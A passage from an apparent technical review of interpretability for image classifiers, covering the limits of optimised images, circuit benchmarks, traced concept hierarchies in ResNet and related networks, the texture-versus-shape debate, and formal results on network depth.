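A network can also be altered to produce misleading optimised images without a separate classifier to distinguish them from photographs. Optimised images usually activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do, so units can be added that stay silent on photographs and respond only when activation exceeds the level photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, adding such units made the optimised images for all 512 neurons look nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

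Most tracing studies use networks that nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They optimised an image for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 as similar as two of different classes. Similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from an optimised image of a cat were about as similar to those from a photograph of a pizza as to those from a photograph of a cat.

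This is a good reason not to use an optimised image to work out which earlier concepts produce a class. It is a weaker reason to doubt the labels of neurons in early and middle layers, because the test used only images optimised for the final classes. Several tests that don't depend on optimised images also support the labels of the curve detectors.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a neuron's response to its best and worst images can't guarantee a better prediction for other images than always guessing the middle of the range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for its best image and 0 for its worst. Its activation for a photograph of fur without a face could be 0.1 or 0.9, and the two extremes don't show which. Guessing 0.5 limits the error to half the range. This is a worst case, and trained neurons may be more predictable. Top images have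 a similar weakness, since even 200 of them come from the same end of the range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and note others' finding that top images can mislead in manipulated networks too.

Testing a label on ordinary photographs is more reliable. *VisionLogic* (2025) maps the image areas that matter to a neuron and runs ablation tests on them. For a supposed "dog face" neuron, one could cover the face in some photographs and an equal area of fur in others. If covering the fur lowers the activation just as much, "dog face" is the wrong label. The photographs should include some that activate the neuron only moderately.

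### Circuits with a known answer

The best test of a tracing method would be to run it on a network whose circuits are known in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make one. Researchers can translate a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train a network in a way that forces it to follow a chosen explanation.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants circuits in real language models. During fine-tuning, labelled examples of one behaviour can update only a chosen set of components, while all other examples update every component. Any circuit for that behaviour should then be inside the set, although exactly which components form the circuit remains unknown. A similar method might work in a convolutional network, for example by letting photographs of zebras update only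 20 neurons in each layer.

For vision models, much of the recent progress is in proving that a circuit matches its network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for small networks that classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and other images. Its circuits are made of individual neurons for the digits and whole convolutional filters for the other images. According to Anani and colleagues, the paper's guarantees cover small changes to the input and depend on exact verification, which is practical only for small models. Such a proof shows that a circuit behaves like the network in that range, but not that its parts are labelled correctly.

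The feather-and-doughnut circuit could serve as a benchmark, because every connection in it is known. Multiplying the weights along each route gives doughnuts and feathers the same link to $A$, even though doughnuts have no effect on $A$ in photographs. Ablating $D$ on a photograph correctly shows no effect, and ablating $F$ removes the response to feathers. Ablating $E$ also removes that response, so a complete trace has to include $E$, even though it detects neither feathers nor doughnuts.

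## What traced cascades show about hierarchy in convolutional networks

In the standard account of convolutional networks, edges combine into textures, textures into parts, and parts into objects. *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2019) cites experiments that support this order, with colours and textures in the lower layers and parts, objects and scenes in the higher ones. But finding wheels in one layer and cars in a later one doesn't show that the network uses its wheel features to detect cars. A concept can also feed a later one without representing a part of it.

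### Parts, kinds and variants

A traced link can represent at least three different relations. In one, a later neuron responds to several parts arranged in the right places. InceptionV1's car detector, whose weights favour windows above wheels, is a well-documented example.

A general concept becomes specific when a later layer splits what an earlier layer represents as one concept. In Kowal and colleagues' graph for the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, the last layer has separate concepts for Blue Jays and other jays, although the class covers both. The cascade from "dog face" to "furry dog face" would be another example, if its labels are right.

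A later neuron can merge variants of a feature by responding to any of them. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combines the two. Similarly, some neurons much earlier in the network respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark, because detectors for both cases excite them.

With inputs of 0 or 1, minimal versions of the three are

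$$\text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{window}+\text{wheel}-1)$$
$$\text{blue jay}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{jay}+\text{blue}-1)$$
$$\text{dog head}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{left-facing}+\text{right-facing})$$

The formulas for "car" and "blue jay" differ only in the names, so the size of the weights is not enough to tell a part from a general concept. It helps to look at where the neurons are active and at the effect of ablating one of the sources.

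| Relation | Where the source is active | Effect of ablating the source |
|---|---|---|
| Parts combine | On a piece of the later concept | Weakens the response to most examples |
| General becomes specific | On the later concept, and on other things of the same kind | Weakens the response to most examples |
| Variants merge | On only some examples of the later concept | Weakens the response to those examples only |

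Cascade diagrams draw the same arrow for all three. Only the first relation is what the standard picture describes.

The concepts a network represents can also become more general with depth. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on VGG-19's activations and found that "mammal" was easier to separate from other concepts in higher layers. This hierarchy runs from specific kinds to broader categories (husky to mammal) rather than from parts to wholes (wheel to car), though the same late layers may contain both.

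### How many concepts each layer has

If a network assembles many small parts into a few large objects, the number of concepts should fall with depth. Kowal and colleagues tested this with their Visual Concept Connectome, which links clusters of image segments across layers. They built graphs covering every layer for ten ImageNet classes in three main networks: VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and a transformer called MViT. The number of concepts per class rose to about 20 at 30 to 40% of the network's depth, its peak, then fell to about two in the final layer, typically the foreground and the background. The branching factor, their measure of how widely a concept's links spread, ranged from 5 to 15 before it also fell to about two.

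They also made graphs with four selected layers, this time for 50 classes. These are the averages for ResNet50, whose blocks form four stages. The last column is the branching factor divided by the number of concepts.

| ResNet50 stage | Concepts | Branching factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 62% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 55% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 99% |

The branching factor of 2.9 in the last row is presumably the number of concepts that feed the class score. It can't be the number of forward links from a stage 4 concept, because only the class score comes after stage 4. If the branching factor also counts incoming links in the other rows, a typical concept in stage 2 or 3 draws on slightly more than half of the concepts in the stage before. This ratio hardly changes between the two stages, so the fall in branching mostly reflects the fall in the number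 of concepts.

It also means the graph looks little like a tree. Stage 3 has about five concepts with five sources each, or roughly 25 links. These links come from only eight stage 2 concepts, so each of the eight feeds about three later concepts on average. A strict hierarchy of parts would have far fewer links, because a wheel concept would feed a truck concept but not a sky concept.

### How much of the pattern the method creates

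The fall to two concepts may be due more to the clustering than to the network. The method makes each layer's segments by dividing those of the following layer, so the number of segments can only grow towards the input. It sets the number of pieces by silhouette score, which requires at least two clusters.

ResNet50's segment sizes suggest that the method usually stopped at this minimum of two pieces. The average segment in stage 4 covers 47.9% of the photograph, which works out at about two segments per photograph. The average falls to 23.9% in stage 3 and 11.9% in stage 2, as if nearly every segment had split into exactly two. If the method has to cut a photograph of a jay into at least two pieces, the bird and its surroundings are the obvious choice. The estimate is rough (for one transformer, the same calculation gives slightly fewer than two segments, which is below the minimum), but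 it makes the split between foreground and background much less surprising.

The next step favours the early layers as well. Of the 25 clusters in each layer, the method discards those with fewer than

$$Y=-102+\frac{217}{1+e^{-0.0004\,t}}$$

members, where $t$ appears to be the number of segments in the layer. The table applies this rule to ResNet50, with the number of segments in a class's 50 photographs estimated from their average size.

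| Stage | Estimated segments | Average cluster size | Minimum size | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,190 | 48 | 32 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 420 | 17 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 209 | 8 | 11 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 104 | 4 | 9 | 3.0 |

In stage 4, clusters have four members on average, but the procedure keeps only those with at least nine, so at most 11 of the 25 clusters can pass, whatever the network has learned. In stage 1, the average cluster passes easily. The procedure would probably find fewer concepts in later layers even if every layer represented the same number.

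Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that another way of choosing the number of segments could give different graphs, though they found that theirs consistently gave meaningful segments. It would be useful to check the results by dividing each layer's photographs independently, and by running the whole method on a network with random weights. The peak in the number of concepts at 30 to 40% of the depth is harder to attribute to the method, because both steps raise the number in layers closer to the input. Something else must lower the number in the earliest layers, although ten classes per network is a small sample.

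Comparisons between networks are safer, since the method is the same for each. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary versions of ResNet50 and VGG-16 with versions trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have altered textures. They also compared them with versions trained using SimCLR, which learns without class labels from altered copies of photographs, including copies with different colours. Networks trained in either of these ways had fewer low-level concepts and combined concepts less. Kowal and colleagues suggest that these networks rely less on texture and colour, which is plausible because the training made both less reliable. The lower part of the hierarchy therefore seems to depend on training as well as on the arrangement of layers.

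### ConceptFlow's shift towards higher levels

Mu and colleagues fixed the levels of their concepts in advance, with three for handwritten digits, topped by whole digits, and four for animals, topped by species. In ConceptFlow, each possible transition from a concept in one neuron to a concept in the next has a probability based on correlations. A concept's transition mass is the sum of the probabilities of all transitions that lead to it.

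In both networks, higher-level concepts receive a larger share of the transition mass in deeper layers. Mu and colleagues show this in charts and describe the increase as clear, but they don't state its size. Each level's share could be compared with an even spread across concepts, which would give whole digits 48% of the mass (10 of 21 concepts) and animal species 20% (10 of 49).

The way they calculate the mass also weakens the result. For the digit network, they keep only each neuron's seven highest-scoring concepts out of 21. The probabilities leading from each of these seven add up to 1, and nearly all of this goes to the later neuron's own top seven, which therefore receive an average of about 1 each. The earlier neuron's other 14 concepts have no correlations to use, so the formula spreads their probability evenly and adds 14/21, or about 0.67, to each of the later neuron's concepts.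 A concept in the later neuron's top seven therefore has an average mass of about 1.67, and one outside it about 0.67.

Later neurons have more high-level concepts in their top seven, as the attention scores had already indicated, and the trend mostly reflects this. The correlations determine only how the top seven's share of the mass is divided among them.

The route that Mu and colleagues found for seals isn't a hierarchy of parts either. It runs from "black" and "furry" to "tail" and "claw", then to "muscle", then to "fast" and "walk", and finally to "seal". Being fast isn't made up of tails and claws, so these concepts more likely correlate because the same animals have them.

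Mu and colleagues also sort the pathways between pairs of neurons by direction. A pathway is bidirectional if it contains at least one transition to a lower-level concept and at least one to a concept at the same or a higher level. Bidirectional pathways were the most common kind in the digit network, and the researchers suggest that low-level and high-level concepts interact in both directions. The network passes signals only from earlier layers to later ones, so a "backward" transition means that the later neuron has the lower-level label.

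Bidirectional pathways would also be common by chance. If a pathway has five transitions and each has a 70% chance of being forward, the chance that it contains both forward and backward transitions is $1-0.7^5-0.3^5$, or about 83%. The forward count includes transitions within a level, such as one from "digit 7" to "digit 4", so even a forward pathway may not progress from parts to wholes.

### Texture, small patches and local shape

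A network can detect parts without using them to recognise the object. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks rely more on surface patterns than on shape. They altered images to give one object the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, and had people and networks classify them. People tended to classify the images by shape, while the networks tended to use texture. If a classifier can recognise a cat from its fur alone, its detectors for ears and heads may matter little to its answer.

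In the same year, Brendel and Bethge built classifiers, known as BagNets, that score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the scores. The sum doesn't depend on where the patches are, so the model can't distinguish a wheel under the car from one above it. It still worked surprisingly well on ImageNet. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network assembles whole objects, though this result doesn't prove that ordinary networks work the same way as BagNets.

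Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outlines. It filled the background as well as the object, so the networks saw more of it than of the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

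Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

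| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. However, modern training often alters photographs in ways that resemble the test, for example by blanking out patches, so some of the improvement may come from practice with damaged pictures.

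The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, though, because the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape, by Burgert and colleagues' measurements. We would therefore expect a larger drop after shuffling even if the network relied on both equally. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. A 3-by-3 grid has four cuts and a 6-by-6 grid has ten, and a network might respond to these straight lines as if they were part of the scene.

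Another test supports their conclusion better. When they suppressed two of shape, texture and colour at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. But networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, presumably because a field can be recognised by its texture whatever its shape.

The basic ResNet50 keeps 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, which is the most telling result for the standard picture. The pieces of a 224-pixel photograph are then about 75 pixels across, large enough to hold a wheel or a face, but the whole object is scrambled. After the 6-by-6 shuffle, the pieces are only 37 pixels across and accuracy collapses. This fits a network that assembles edges into parts and then counts the parts, making little use of their arrangement.

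The last step of the network makes such counting easy. ResNet50 averages each final activation map over all positions before it calculates the class scores:

$$\text{score}_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_k(p)$$

Here $P$ is the number of positions, $w_{kc}$ is the weight from neuron $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is the bias. Moving a response from one position to another doesn't change the score. The arrangement of parts can affect the class only if an earlier neuron responds to that arrangement, as the car detector responds to the arrangement of windows and wheels. Burgert and colleagues also cite studies that found deeper layers contain shape information that networks don't use consistently when they classify. So a trace that ends at a car detector doesn't show that the network needs this detector to classify an image as "sports car".

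### Residual blocks that refine a concept

The standard picture also suggests that each layer moves up a level. Skip connections give a network another option. If $x_l$ is the input to a residual block and $F_l$ is the calculation done by its convolutions, the output of most blocks in ResNet50 is

$$x_{l+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_l+F_l(x_l)\big)$$

The block only has to compute a change. If a "wheel" neuron has an activation of 2 and the next three blocks add 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, its activation goes to 2.5, then 2.3, then 2.7. A block might raise it because there is a tyre around the spokes, or lower it because there are numbers around the rim, as on a clock. The evidence for a wheel improves, but a trace would show "wheel" leading to "wheel" three times. This may happen in the circuits from *Granular Concept Circuits* in which the same neuron number appears in block after block.

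A network can refine existing concepts and still build a hierarchy. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* found some neurons that mostly overwrite their input and others that mostly pass it on, so one block can refine some concepts while it builds others. But ResNet50's 16 blocks don't necessarily produce 16 levels of concepts, and the depth at which a concept appears is only a rough guide to its complexity.

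The four-stage graphs of ResNet50 can't show whether a block constructs a concept or only refines it. Their link from stage 2 to stage 3 spans six blocks, any of which could construct the later concept. To find out which does, one could bypass each block's convolutions in turn and measure which later concepts disappear. If a block only refines "wheel", the wheel neuron should become less accurate without it but still respond to most wheels.

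### What a formal model proves about depth

Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn study theoretically how many layers a network needs to recognise concepts that already form a hierarchy. In their model, level 0 contains the basic concepts, and every higher concept has exactly $k$ children in the level below. No two concepts share a child, so the hierarchy consists of separate trees. One neuron represents each concept and fires only if its weighted input reaches a threshold.

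Recognition has to tolerate missing parts. A neuron must fire if the network recognises at least a fraction $r_2$ of its concept's children, and must not fire if the fraction is below $r_1$. Between these thresholds, the neuron may or may not fire. The same rule applies at every level.

They prove that a hierarchy with $\ell$ levels above the basic concepts needs no more than $\ell$ layers above the input. The construction copies the hierarchy into the network. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from its concept's children, 0 from everything else, and a threshold of $(r_1+r_2)k/2$. With $k=10$, $r_1=0.51$ and $r_2=0.8$, the threshold is 6.55, so the neuron fires when eight children are recognised but not when only five are.

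They also prove that a network with one layer above the input can't recognise a hierarchy with two levels above the input, for a range of values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ that includes these. The reason is easiest to see with equal weights. Suppose a top concept has ten children, each with ten children of its own, and each of the 100 grandchildren contributes 1 when present.

| What is present | Children recognised | Total input | Correct response |
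|---|---|---|---|
| 8 grandchildren in each of 8 families | 8 | 64 | Fire |
| All 10 in each of 5 families, 5 in each of the other 5 | 5 | 75 | Don't fire |

The neuron has to fire at 64 but not at 75, which no threshold allows. Unequal weights don't help, because we can always choose the lightest grandchildren for the first case and the heaviest for the second. The first total is then at most 64% of the full weight, and the second is at least 75%. A second layer solves the problem because it evaluates each child separately before the top neuron counts the children.

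This is a good argument for intermediate concepts, but it covers only two levels and one layer. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn mention a preliminary extension to more levels, but it depends on an assumption they consider too strong, so the general lower bound remains open. The model also doesn't represent where parts are. Its learning result requires training examples ordered so that the network learns every child concept before its parent, while ordinary training adjusts all the layers of a classifier together.

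The assumption that concepts share no children fits the traced graphs especially poorly, since a concept in ResNet50's second stage feeds about three concepts in the third. *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts II* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting a concept share a limited fraction of its children with others at its level. It also adds feedback from parents to children, so that recognising a dog can help the network recognise a partly hidden leg. The classifiers traced here have no feedback, and their concepts may overlap more than the limit allows.

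Neither version proves that an image classifier needs a hierarchy. The theorem applies to a network that must give the right answer for every combination of parts, including cases such as the two in the table. A BagNet adds up evidence from patches much as the single layer adds up grandchildren, and its success suggests that classifying ImageNet photographs seldom requires telling such cases apart.
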